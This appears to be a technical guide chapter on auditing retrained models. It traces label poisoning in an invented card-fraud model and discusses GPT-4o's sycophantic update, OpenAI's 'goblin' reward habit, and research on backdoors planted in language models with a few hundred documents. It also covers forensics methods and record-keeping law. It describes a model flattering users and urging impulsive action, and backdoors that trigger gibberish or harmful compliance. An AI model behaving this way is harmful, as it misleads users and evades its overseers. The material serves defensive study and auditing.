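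Real updates often contain more than two changes. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

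Returning to the old model was much easier than explaining the fault. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company initially thought that together they might have made the model more sycophantic.

One change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its later account, it is more cautious about the cause and does not report retraining the model with one of the changes removed.

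The company's tests had also mostly missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, and the company released the update. Halving and controlled retraining both need such an evaluation to sort the versions into good and bad.

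The card issuer's method of testing every combination soon requires a large number of runs. Three changes produce eight combinations, or 40 runs with five seeds each, and ten changes produce 1,024 combinations. Starting from the full update and removing one change at a time takes fewer runs. This can expose a combination of changes that look harmless alone, because removing any essential part makes the fault disappear. It fails if two changes can each cause the fault on their own, since removing either one leaves the other in place.

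### OpenAI's search for the source of the goblins

A year later, OpenAI had more success with a milder fault. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The increase did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when the habit became much more noticeable.

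OpenAI found the first useful clue by sorting ChatGPT's answers by personality setting. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI then checked answers from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores given to its answers. Staff compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with those words.

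This did not explain why goblins also appeared when the Nerdy setting was off. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. It concluded that the habit had spread from one setting to the other. Staff also found many examples containing the words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. OpenAI suggests that reusing models' answers as training data reinforced the habit.

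The investigation depended on stored training answers that staff could score again or compare by reward. Records of code and settings alone would not have shown which answers earned higher rewards. OpenAI does not report training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward, so the evidence is weaker than a controlled retraining would provide. But the pattern across datasets and the timing both support OpenAI's explanation.

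OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and staff noticed the same habit in that model, so they added an instruction in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, telling it to avoid mentioning goblins.

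## Finding the poisoned examples, their source and the other models affected

The staff of the invented card issuer know that the snapshot for run 397 lowered recall, and now need to find which of its 4 billion payments caused the drop. Model 396 was trained on the previous night's snapshot and did well, so they start with what changed between the two snapshots.

A program that compares the snapshots finds about 40 million new payments, a similar number that have dropped out of the 100-day window, and 70,000 older payments whose labels have changed. Of the relabelled payments, 55,000 went from "fraud" to "legitimate". According to the log of label changes, those 55,000 changes came from four payment processors, A to D, which all sent files of withdrawn disputes on 13 September. Customers do withdraw disputes, so any of the four files could be correct.

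### Why averages can miss the poison

Summary statistics would probably not reveal the poisoned examples. Suppose 40,000 of the new labels are false. The share of frauds in the snapshot then falls from 0.051% to 0.050%, and the average amount, the number of rows and the mix of merchants stay the same. A deliberate attack can use far fewer false labels.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how little poisoned data can compromise a model. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models from scratch on text that contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights), and each learned from about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter. For the two smaller sizes,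 the researchers also tried half and double that amount of text. They trained each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers gave each model 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity (a measure of unpredictability) of the text it wrote next. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger means the text is noticeably damaged. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

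The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attack worked almost equally well on both. So few documents would not visibly change any average over the whole training set, and an evaluation without the trigger would not reveal the attack.

The researchers chose gibberish, a narrow behaviour, because they could measure it without further training. In smaller experiments, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German followed the same pattern. The pattern also held for a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours, and the study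 did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that usually follows.

The figure of 250 does not apply to fraud models. A model easily learns a phrase that appears nowhere else in its training text, but a few hundred false labels on ordinary payments would probably have less effect, because many similar payments are labelled correctly. The study does show, however, that the percentage of bad rows is a poor guide to the damage they can do.

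### Leaving out one contributor at a time

If the trail names a contributor for every row, the staff can test whole contributors instead of single rows. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, proposed this in 2017 for models that retrain regularly, and card fraud was one of their examples. They reasoned that an attacker can usually take over only some of the sources, so poisoned rows tend to share a device, an account or a supplier. Their method has four steps:

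1. Divide the untrusted rows into groups by source.
2. Train one model on all the rows and another on all the rows except one group.
3. Score both models on a separate set of trusted examples.
4. If the model without the group does better, remove the group for good, then go on to the next.

A second version works without trusted examples. It splits each group's rows evenly between a training set and an evaluation set, and tests a suspected group by leaving it out of both. If the group stayed in the evaluation set, its own bad rows could make it look useful. In a small simulation, removing the poisoned rows from the training set moved the model's decision boundary from 2.84 to −0.20, close to the true value of 0. Measured accuracy still fell from 82% to 78%, because the evaluation set contained poisoned rows on which the better model's correct predictions were counted as errors. Removing those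 rows too raised accuracy to 93%.

Baracaldo and colleagues tested the version with trusted examples on simple classifiers, using simulated devices as the sources. With 50 data points per device and 30% of the devices compromised, a model trained on all the data was 50% accurate, no better than guessing. Filtering raised accuracy to 73%, compared with 93% for a model trained only on unpoisoned data. With 10% of the devices compromised, filtering lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 83.4%, probably because it removed data from uncompromised devices. In one experiment, filtering only improved accuracy when there were at least 120 trusted examples.

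The method retrains the model once per group. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest grouping card payments by account, but the issuer has millions of accounts and each run takes two and a half hours. The log has already narrowed the possible sources to four processors, so the issuer can group payments by processor instead. For trusted examples, it can use the checked payments it keeps out of training.

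The staff restore one processor's labels at a time to their values in the run 396 snapshot. This is a cleaner test than deleting the processor's rows, because losing good data can also lower recall. A fifth version restores all four processors' labels together. The staff train each version with five seeds, and the 25 runs take 62.5 hours on one machine.

| Labels restored (invented example) | Average recall |
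| --- | --- |
| None (from the earlier experiment) | 89.1% |
| Processor A | 89.2% |
| Processor B | 89.0% |
| Processor C | 90.9% |
| Processor D | 89.1% |
| All four | 91.0% |

Processor C's file caused the fall in recall. It had changed the labels of 40,000 frauds, all small online gift card purchases, which made up about 2% of the frauds in the snapshot. A model that used to catch 91% of such frauds and now misses nearly all of them would lose about 1.8 points of recall, which matches the fall.

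The method assumes that sources act independently, and the version with all four processors covers cases where they don't. If C and D had both sent the same false labels, restoring either set alone might have changed little. Recall would then have recovered only in the last row.

### Working back from one wrong answer

Some attacks leave overall recall unchanged, so removing the guilty contributor would not improve the score. The only evidence may be a single wrong answer, such as a large payment from a stolen card that the model passed with high confidence. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, start from one such answer and clear innocent training examples until only the guilty ones are left:

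1. For each training example, estimate how the model's final layer would change if the model forgot that example.
2. Sort the examples into two clusters with similar effects.
3. Adjust a copy of the model so that it has no opinion about one cluster but keeps its answers on all the other examples.
4. Give the copy the input that produced the wrong answer. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, clear that cluster.
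5. Divide the remaining examples again, and stop when no further cluster can be cleared.

Let *x* be the input, *y* the wrong answer, F the original model and F⁻ the adjusted copy. The loss ℓ is low when a model is confident in *y*. The test in step 4 is

ℓ(F⁻(*x*), *y*) ≤ ℓ(F(*x*), *y*)

In one attack on an image classifier, the original model's loss was 0.09. Unlearning an innocent cluster of training examples from a copy of the model lowered the loss to 0.02, while unlearning the poisoned examples raised it to 6.91. Testing examples in groups is essential because one poisoned example among thousands has little effect by itself.

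Shan and colleagues tested the method on nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 wrong answers for each. Its precision, the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, was at least 98.4%, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. The search took 11 minutes for 50,000 small images and about three and a half hours for 2.6 million photographs of faces, on a single GPU. Older methods, which look for odd examples without starting from a wrong answer, did well on simple attacks but badly on harder ones. For a backdoor in a malware detector, one older method had a precision of 2.1%, compared with 99.2% for the new method.

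Attackers who knew about the method could disguise their poison as ordinary data, but this weakened the attack. Against the face recogniser, the strongest disguise that still let the attack work at all cut its success rate from 99.5% to 28.3%, and the method's precision was still 95.9%.

These results come from favourable conditions. In the image backdoor tests, poison made up 10% of the training data by default, a far larger share than in the 250-document study. Shan and colleagues also assume that the attacker controls some of the data but nothing else in the pipeline. That assumption excludes attacks by many of the card issuer's own engineers, who can change more than the data.

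The staff should start the search from a fraud that model 396 caught and model 397 missed. Even a good fraud model misses 9% of frauds, and a search that started from one of those would lead to rows that weren't poisoned.

The issuer's training set has 81.76 million rows after sampling, 31 times as many as the face dataset. If the time grows in proportion to the number of rows, one GPU of the same kind would need about four and a half days, though a fraud model's smaller final layer should shorten this. The trail can save most of that work. Model 396 had already been trained on nearly all the rows without harm, so the staff can begin with the new and relabelled rows, about 1% of the total.

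### Estimating influence

Influence estimation gives every training example a score for how much it contributed to a particular answer. The ideal would be to retrain without each example in turn, which is impossible for millions of rows. TracIn, an established shortcut, uses checkpoints that the pipeline saved during training. At each checkpoint *t*, the *gradient* of an example's loss shows in which direction, and how strongly, that example would push the weights. If *g* denotes a gradient and *η* the size of the training step, the influence of example *z* on answer *x* is roughly

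Σₜ *η*ₜ ⟨*g*ₜ(*z*), *g*ₜ(*x*)⟩

The product in angle brackets is large when both gradients are long and point the same way. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, found that this score underrates examples the model has learned well. Such examples have low loss and short gradients, so they score low even if they caused the answer. Poisoned examples are often easy to learn, so the score can miss them.

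Suppose the wrong answer has the gradient (1, 0). The dot product with this gradient is 3 for a difficult but clean payment with the gradient (3, 4), and 0.1 for a poisoned payment that the model has learned well, with the gradient (0.1, 0). Hammoudeh and Lowd divide each gradient by its length, so they compare only directions. The clean payment then scores 0.6 and the poisoned one 1.

In one experiment, a classifier was trained on 10,000 ordinary images and 150 handwritten zeros. When it was tested on a new zero, the older estimators failed to rank the 150 zeros as influential. The correction improved a combined measure of precision and completeness by up to 25 times. In attack tests, it often identified all the malicious examples without flagging a clean one. It can also be used to search for the attacker's target, because an answer that depends on an unusual number of highly influential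 examples is suspicious in itself. An issuer that suspects an attack but has no wrong answer to start from could scan its recent high-value payments this way.

For an investigation, a score for each contributor is often more useful than one for each row. In *UTrace*, Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) compute such scores for models that several organisations train together without showing one another their data. They add up the scores of only the most relevant examples from each organisation, since an average over 10,000 rows would hide the effect of 50 poisoned ones. To save space, they store compressed gradients from the model's final layer, which lets an investigator compute the scores after the organisations have deleted their data. They tested the method against ten attacks on four datasets of images, text and malware.

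Rose and colleagues also explain why methods that make a model forget one contributor at a time can fail. If an attacker puts the same poison into two organisations' data, the attack still works after the model forgets either one, so neither appears to be the source. Influence scores avoid this problem because both copies move the weights towards the wrong answer.

### When the data are unbalanced

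A contributor can have a high influence score for an innocent reason. In the invented example, the model wrongly labelled fraud as "legitimate". A processor that handles mostly supermarket payments has supplied millions of correct examples of that label, which make the model more likely to label any payment "legitimate", including the missed fraud.

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes FLForensics, a system for finding malicious participants when many clients train on their own data and send only weight updates to a server. FLForensics saves the shared model and the clients' updates at chosen points. It then scores each client's influence on the model's wrong answer and, separately, on an unrelated input with the same label, which can be random. A malicious client scores high only on the first, while a client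 with many honest examples of the label scores high on both. The researchers tested the system on five datasets with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious by default.

Jia and colleagues also found that Poison Forensics and Hammoudeh and Lowd's estimator perform worse on unbalanced data, even when all the data are in one place. Only 2.4% of the card issuer's training rows are fraud after sampling, so its staff should calculate both scores for each processor and confirm the result by retraining before they act on it.

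### Tracing a language model's output

The poison-tracing experiments above mostly used classifiers, which have far fewer weights than a modern language model. Recent work on language models is less conclusive. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) argues that existing methods struggle with the number of weights, and proposes comparing the model's internal representations of texts instead. This method can identify an influential document or particular phrases within it. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) adjust the model slightly to make a text it has written more or less likely, then measure which training examples it predicts better or worse. They report better results than earlier methods but still call the general problem open.

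Tracing a model's behaviour to particular training data is harder when the model was trained in several stages. According to *DebugLM* (2026), estimates made after training become unstable when the data and objectives change between stages, as they do in most current models. An organisation that fine-tunes a model every month has this problem, so it should save checkpoints from each stage.

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested a simpler task. They further trained nine language models on an invented encyclopedia, asked questions about it, and ranked the articles by how well each supported the model's answer. The encyclopedia included decoy articles on the same topics with the crucial facts removed. The best ordinary search method put the right article among the top ten 37.3% of the time. Their own method raised this to 52.2%, so an auditor who read all ten articles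 would still miss the source in nearly half the cases.

Plain text search can do better when the model has copied its source. *TRACEALIGN* (2025) describes OLMoTrace, a tool that links a model's output to identical passages in its training data. OLMoTrace would not help with the gibberish attack, because the output is random and matches no document. But an investigator who knew the trigger phrase could find the poisoned documents by searching for it, if someone had kept a searchable copy of the training text.

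### Which fields earn their storage

| Search | Data it needs | Contributor labels | Checkpoints | What else it needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving out one contributor | Full snapshot | Essential | Only the starting weights | Trusted test examples |
| Poison Forensics | Full snapshot | Needed to trace the flagged rows | Only the final model | A wrong answer caused by the poison |
| Hammoudeh and Lowd's estimator | Full snapshot | Needed to trace the flagged rows | Several per run | A suspicious answer, or many to scan |
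| UTrace | Saved gradients | Essential | Gradients at several points | A wrong answer |
| FLForensics | Saved weight updates | Essential | Shared model at several points | A wrong answer and an unrelated input |
| Text search | Searchable snapshot | Needed to trace the source | None | Copied text or a known trigger |

Contributor labels are the most useful records for the storage they need. An eight-byte batch number on each of the issuer's 4 billion rows takes up 32 GB before compression, less than 2% of the snapshot, and every search depends on it at some stage. Snapshots need more storage, about 20 GB of new data a night, or 7.3 TB a year. Without them, the staff could not compare the labels for runs 396 and 397 or retrain on corrected ones.

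The issuer can more easily do without checkpoints, because only the influence methods need them and it can produce close substitutes later by repeating the run from its snapshot and seeds. If the fraud model's weights take up 200 MB, saving ten checkpoints per run adds 2 GB a night. Repeating the run isn't feasible for a language model that takes months to train, so saving its checkpoints is well worth the space.

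### From the examples to a person

The batch number on the 40,000 relabelled payments leads to processor C's file, and the log of data writes gives the file's digest. The staff hash the stored copy, confirm that the digests match, and open the file. All 40,000 payments have code 14, which the issuer's import job reads as "dispute withdrawn". Processor C replies that it has used 14 for "fraud confirmed" since a software update on 12 September.

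So the file was correct by C's new rules, but the import job still followed the old ones. That would be an honest error, but a dishonest employee at C could have sent the same file and given the same explanation. The staff need evidence from outside their own audit trail, such as a dated notice of the new codes or confirmation from another bank that it received files with the same change.

The 3,000 labels that changed before run 395 are easier to trace to a person. The log shows that the edit came from employee 30652's account, after a sign-in with a password and a phone code. Someone who had tricked the employee into reading out that code would have left the same entry. Baracaldo and colleagues similarly note that the account recorded for a social media post is usually accurate, even though someone may have hacked it. The staff therefore need other evidence before they accuse the employee.

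An audit trail may not identify who poisoned data taken from the web. A good trail records the page's address, the time of the download and the digest of the text, but the author may have used a false name or posted anonymously on a forum. In that case, the model's owner can block the site and look for other pages from it, but cannot hold anyone responsible.

Search algorithms also flag clean examples by mistake, at a predictable rate. If Poison Forensics flags 1,000 payments with a precision of 98.4%, about 16 of them were not poisoned, and those 16 may belong to different customers. One flagged payment is therefore not enough to accuse anyone, but 900 from one merchant would justify questions.

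The person who starts an investigation can also cause it to go wrong. Rose and colleagues assume that the people who report wrong answers are honest, but note that a dishonest one could deliberately incriminate a data owner. An employee who chooses which missed fraud to start the search from has some influence over what it finds. The issuer should record who chose the case and repeat the search from several other missed frauds.

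### Every other model that used the data

Processor C's file created version 8863 of the labels table. Each later version also contains its false labels until someone corrects them, so a forward search must cover all those versions. A search for runs that read exactly version 8863 would find nothing, since run 397 read version 8871. The full search might return this list:

| What the search finds (invented example) | Connection to the false labels |
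| --- | --- |
| Fraud models 397 to 412 | Read the labels, and 398 to 412 also started from an affected model |
| A model that rates merchants, trained on 20 September | Read the labels but shares no weights with the fraud models |
| A small backup model, trained on 23 September | Learned to imitate the scores of model 405 |

The backup model was not trained directly on the labels table, so the search finds it only if the platform recorded model 405's scores as one of its inputs. Teams often overlook this kind of link, though the habit of mentioning goblins probably spread among OpenAI's models partly through the reuse of models' answers as training data. Copies sent outside the issuer, for instance to a sister company, appear only if the deployment records include them.

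The staff should score each of these models on the gift-card frauds, even those later trained on clean data, because that training may not have fixed them. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text after the language-switching attack, the backdoor weakened slowly. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poison into the training data, but they could not explain why from only three mixtures.

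The deployment times show which customers the fault affected. At about 20,000 frauds a day, a loss of 1.8 points means 360 more missed frauds a day, or nearly 5,800 over the 16 days that models 397 to 412 were in use. Staff can rescore the payments from that period with a good model and review those it flags.

### Rolling back, retraining or removing the influence

The issuer rolled back to model 380 when the investigation began, and it now knows enough to choose a newer one. Model 396 scores 91.0%, but it descends from model 395, which was trained on the 3,000 altered labels. Model 394 is the latest with no known bad data in its history, but it can only be a stopgap because it will go out of date within weeks.

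For the card issuer, retraining is the right fix. The staff correct the import job and the 40,000 labels, take a new snapshot, and start one run from the weights of model 394. They don't need to repeat the 18 nightly runs since then, because the new snapshot covers the past 100 days. They should test the result on the gift-card frauds as well as on overall recall.

The merchant model needs retraining on the corrected labels too. Retraining the backup model can wait until there is a good fraud model for it to imitate.

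The third option is *machine unlearning*, which tries to remove the influence of particular examples from a trained model without fully retraining it. Shan and colleagues note that methods with mathematical guarantees need a lot of computation and quickly get worse as the number of examples grows. The faster method in Poison Forensics only has to show whether a cluster affects one answer. Rose and colleagues found that its result differs considerably from that of a model not trained on the data, and that an attacker can exploit the difference.

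Unlearning may be the only practical choice for a language model that took months to train. After unlearning, the owner should keep testing the model for the bad behaviour, using the trigger if known, and record the repaired model as a descendant of the poisoned one.

Whichever repair they choose, the staff should keep the faulty snapshot and models 395 to 412 as evidence. They should also mark the snapshot and models in the metadata store, so that the promotion gate blocks any new model that starts from those weights or uses that snapshot.

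## Checking a trail against law, official guidance and a drill

The invented card issuer's staff want to keep the faulty snapshot as evidence, but it holds millions of customers' payments, which the issuer is not allowed to store indefinitely. Some laws require companies to keep records, and others require them to delete personal data. Lawmakers wrote most of these laws without nightly retraining in mind.

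### The EU AI Act

The main record-keeping duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

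These duties don't apply to the invented fraud classifier, because Annex III includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness but excludes those that detect financial fraud. Suppose the issuer also has a model, retrained every month, that helps decide who gets a card. That model would be high-risk, and the issuer would be its *provider*, the Act's term for whoever develops a system and puts it into service under its own name.

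The Act has separate rules for logs of a system in use and for documents about its training. The logs record which applications the model scored, when, and with what result. A provider could have years of these logs and still be unable to explain why last month's version turns down more people.

| Provision | Subject | Main requirement | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 10 | Training | Manage the origin, preparation and labelling of data, and check for bias | A fixed copy or digest of the data that each run read |
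| Article 11 and Annex IV | Training | Describe the data, training methods, tests and later changes | A separate record for each run, and who started it |
| Article 12 | Use | Log events automatically | The training data and, for most systems, a list of fields |
| Article 18 | Mainly design and training | Keep the documentation for ten years | Snapshots and logs |
| Article 19 | Use | Keep the logs for at least six months | Retraining records |

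Annex IV comes closest to requiring a retraining record. It covers how the provider obtained, selected and labelled the training data, and it requires test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that the provider must draw up this documentation before the system goes on the EU market and keep it up to date. Someone investigating a degraded model needs the facts of each run, even if a good general description of the monthly process might satisfy an inspector.

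*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime" of the system. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system after its release. The article sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification. These include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result.

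*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* reports that current logs typically cover inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. It argues that this is too little where people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from poor delegation or oversight. The crucial field for tracing a training fault is the model version, ideally recorded as a digest, because it links a disputed decision to a retraining record.

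Article 12 also requires the logs to help identify a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. The Act lets providers of systems that continue to learn describe changes in advance, and changes within that description don't count as substantial. The issuer's retraining records would need to show that each monthly run stayed within the description.

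Systems already in use when the European Union's duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is debatable whether retraining alone changes a system's design. A provider would have a stronger case for remaining exempt if its records showed that only the data had changed, not the code or settings.

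### Ten years and six months

The EU AI Act's *Article 18* sets the ten-year period, which starts when the system goes on the market or into service. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* reproduces the list of what the provider must keep:

- the technical documentation;
- documents about the quality-management system;
- changes approved by notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess some systems;
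- those bodies' decisions;
- the EU declaration of conformity.

The six-month minimum for logs comes from Article 19, though a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing lists it under Article 12. The minimum applies to logs the provider controls, and other laws can change the period. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial-services law requires.

Six months can be too short a time to keep logs. If a customer complains in the eighth month that the issuer unfairly refused her a card, the log may be gone, and nobody can tell which version of the model scored her. The issuer should keep its logs for at least as long as a customer can bring a claim, if data-protection law allows it.

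Retraining records are small enough to keep for the full ten years. At 3 KB each, even the fraud pipeline's nightly records would total about 11 MB. Its snapshots would grow by about 73 TB over the same period, and Article 18 does not list them.

### US medicines and medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had rules for electronic audit trails since 1997, in federal regulation 21 CFR Part 11. One aim of the official online text, eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, is that a signer "cannot readily repudiate the signed record as not genuine". Companies must use "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" for entries and actions that create, modify or delete records. Changes "shall not obscure previously recorded information", and companies must keep the trail at least as long as the records it covers. They must also be able to detect altered records and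 retrieve records readily.

These rules are more specific about alteration than the AI Act's Article 12. They suit a technician's change to a label on a medical scan, if the label belongs to a record they cover, but are less suited to an automated job that retrains a model at 02:00. The audit-trail clause refers to "operator entries and actions", and the section does not require a digest of the data or a link from a model to its parent.

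Part 11 also covers fewer records than its wording suggests. FDA's *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003) says that it applies to electronic records that another FDA rule requires or that companies submit to the agency. The FDA also said there that it did not intend to enforce the audit-trail clause while it re-examined Part 11, though it would still enforce the underlying rules and the limits on access. A device maker should therefore find out which underlying rule, if any, requires its retraining records. The FDA recommends writing that decision down and basing the choice of audit trail on a documented risk assessment.

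Since late 2022, US law has also let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a medical device. The plan describes future changes to the device, how the manufacturer will carry out and test them, and their risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. For a model that detects tumours, the plan might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals if the new version finds at least as many tumours as the old one.

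A retraining record for such a device needs two extra fields: the plan's version and the result of each test the plan requires. Without them, the maker could not easily prove that its fourteenth version stayed within the plan. The plan sets the conditions for retraining in advance, so it can't replace a record of the data each run actually read.

### What the NSA and ETSI recommend

The data-security sheet that the NSA and its partner agencies published in May 2025 is voluntary, but it goes further than these laws in protecting the data's history. It recommends a signed database with an "immutable, append-only ledger of data changes", so that no single party can alter the data without detection. When someone permanently changes an item, such as by cropping an image, the new version should be stored as a separate entry with a note of what changed. The training program should check the database's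 certificate before each run. If the check fails, the program should abort the run and staff should audit the whole database.

The sheet covers little about runs and people. It does not require a record of who started a run or approved the model, and it sets no retention periods. It also advises against storing suspicious data. That makes sense for the training database, but an investigator may need those data as evidence, so the invented issuer should quarantine a suspicious file and log its digest.

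The NSA also offers a rule of thumb that gradual changes suggest drift and abrupt ones suggest an attacker. In the invented example, however, the abrupt fall came from processor C's new use of a code. A patient attacker could also cause a gradual fall. The rule may help staff decide what to check first, but the speed of a change is weak evidence of anyone's intent.

ETSI, a European standards organisation, published a baseline standard for AI security in December 2025. In such standards "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so the choice of verb matters. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) contains these clauses:

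| Clause | Operative words | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.1.2-3 | Developers "shall document and create an audit trail", covering models, datasets and prompts | The fields, and protection against alteration |
| 5.2.4-1.2 | Developers "shall release cryptographic hashes for model components" that they make available to others | Datasets, and models that stay inside the company |
| 5.2.4-2.1 | Documentation of public training data "should include" its source and the time of collection | A digest of the content |
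| 5.2.4-3 | Developers "should" have an audit log of changes to prompts and other configuration | Who started each training run |
| 5.4.2-1 | Operators "shall log system and user actions" | How long to keep the logs |

The fraud model never leaves the issuer, so the issuer could meet the clause on hashes without hashing anything. The clause on public data helps a developer who hears that someone poisoned a website last March to check whether its own copy dates from then. The ETSI standard also recommends that developers treat a major update like a new model and test its security again, but it doesn't define "major". A team that retrains every night should write its own definition, such as any change to the code, the list of data suppliers or the type of model.

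### Permanent records and the right to erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, in certain circumstances, to have a company erase their personal data. It also forbids companies to keep data in identifiable form longer than necessary. The AI Act leaves these rules almost entirely in place and adds another deletion duty. In exceptional cases, a company may use sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias in a model, but it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

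The right to erasure has exceptions for data that a company must keep under another law or needs for a legal claim. If the invented issuer is in a dispute with processor C, the second exception might cover the faulty snapshot, but it would hardly justify keeping every snapshot for ten years. The issuer should record the reason for each exception and a review date.

The NSA acknowledges that old data may sometimes need to be deleted from an append-only database, but it does not explain how to reconcile deletion with the append-only rule. It recommends securely erasing disks before a company reuses or discards them, for example by destroying the encryption key. The ETSI standard requires secure deletion when a company retires a model, but does not specify how much of the audit trail to keep.

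Write-once storage can make the conflict worse. If the issuer puts a readable snapshot of customers' data under a ten-year lock that nobody can remove, it can't comply with an erasure request. It should lock the retraining records and keep the customers' data in storage that allows deletion.

### Why a plain hash can still identify someone

Replacing each card number in the log with its SHA-256 digest doesn't reliably hide the number. Nobody can calculate the number directly from the digest, but anyone can hash possible numbers until one matches. A typical card number has 16 digits. The first eight usually identify the issuer and card type, and the last is a check digit calculated from the others. That leaves seven unknown digits, or 10 million possible numbers, which a computer can test in ten seconds at a million tries per second.

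If the same card number always produces the same digest, anyone with the log can also use the digest to link one customer's payments without recovering the number.

The digest of a whole snapshot carries little of this risk, because someone testing a guess about one payment would also need every other byte of the 2 TB. The risk grows as the hashed pieces get smaller. If the tree hashes each row separately, a neighbour who knows when and where a customer shopped might be able to guess the rest of the row.

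A *keyed hash*, such as HMAC, combines the data with a secret key before hashing. Outsiders without the key can't test guesses at the data, but the issuer can, so the hash is still personal data for the issuer. If all customers share one key, the issuer can't forget one person without breaking the links for everyone. A separate key for each customer solves this, because destroying one key leaves the other customers' entries usable.

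The issuer can also encrypt each customer's rows with that customer's own key and destroy the key when it has to erase them. Five million 32-byte keys take up only 160 MB. If the pipeline hashes the encrypted files, their digests will still match after an erasure, which suits an audit trail. But a copy of the key left in a backup would undo the erasure, and so would a decrypted working table. The issuer should ask its data-protection authority whether destroying the key is enough, since the encrypted data remain and someone may eventually break the encryption.

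The simplest method is to keep personal data out of the log. The log then contains row numbers, batch numbers and the digests of large chunks, and the payments stay in a separate store.

| Method | How the issuer erases one customer | What still works afterwards | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyed hash | Destroys the customer's hashing key | Links between other customers' records | Protects identifiers only, not the snapshot |
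| Destroying encryption keys | Destroys the customer's encryption key | All digests of the encrypted files | A surviving key or readable copy undoes it |
| Personal data outside the log | Deletes the rows from the separate store | The whole log and all unchanged chunks | Changed chunks no longer match |

The card issuer should keep personal data out of the log and encrypt each customer's data separately in its snapshots. A small team could start with just the first of these.

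The log also contains personal data about employees. Employee 20417 has rights under the GDPR, even though the trail is useful only if the issuer can identify him from it. The log should contain his number but not his name. The staff directory links the two, and the issuer can delete his directory entry when it no longer has a lawful reason to identify him.

### What an investigation loses with the data

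If the issuer deletes a whole snapshot and keeps only its digest, investigators can no longer compare labels, retrain on corrected data or search for poisoned rows. The digest is useful only if another copy turns up. For example, processor C might still have the file it sent on 13 September, and the file's digest in the log of data writes would show whether C's copy matches what the issuer received.

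Before deleting a snapshot, the issuer can save a signed summary of the number of rows and label changes for each contributor. It can also keep the models and their test results if it is allowed to. The summary would show that processor C had relabelled 40,000 frauds, but not that they were all small gift card purchases, unless someone had thought to count those.

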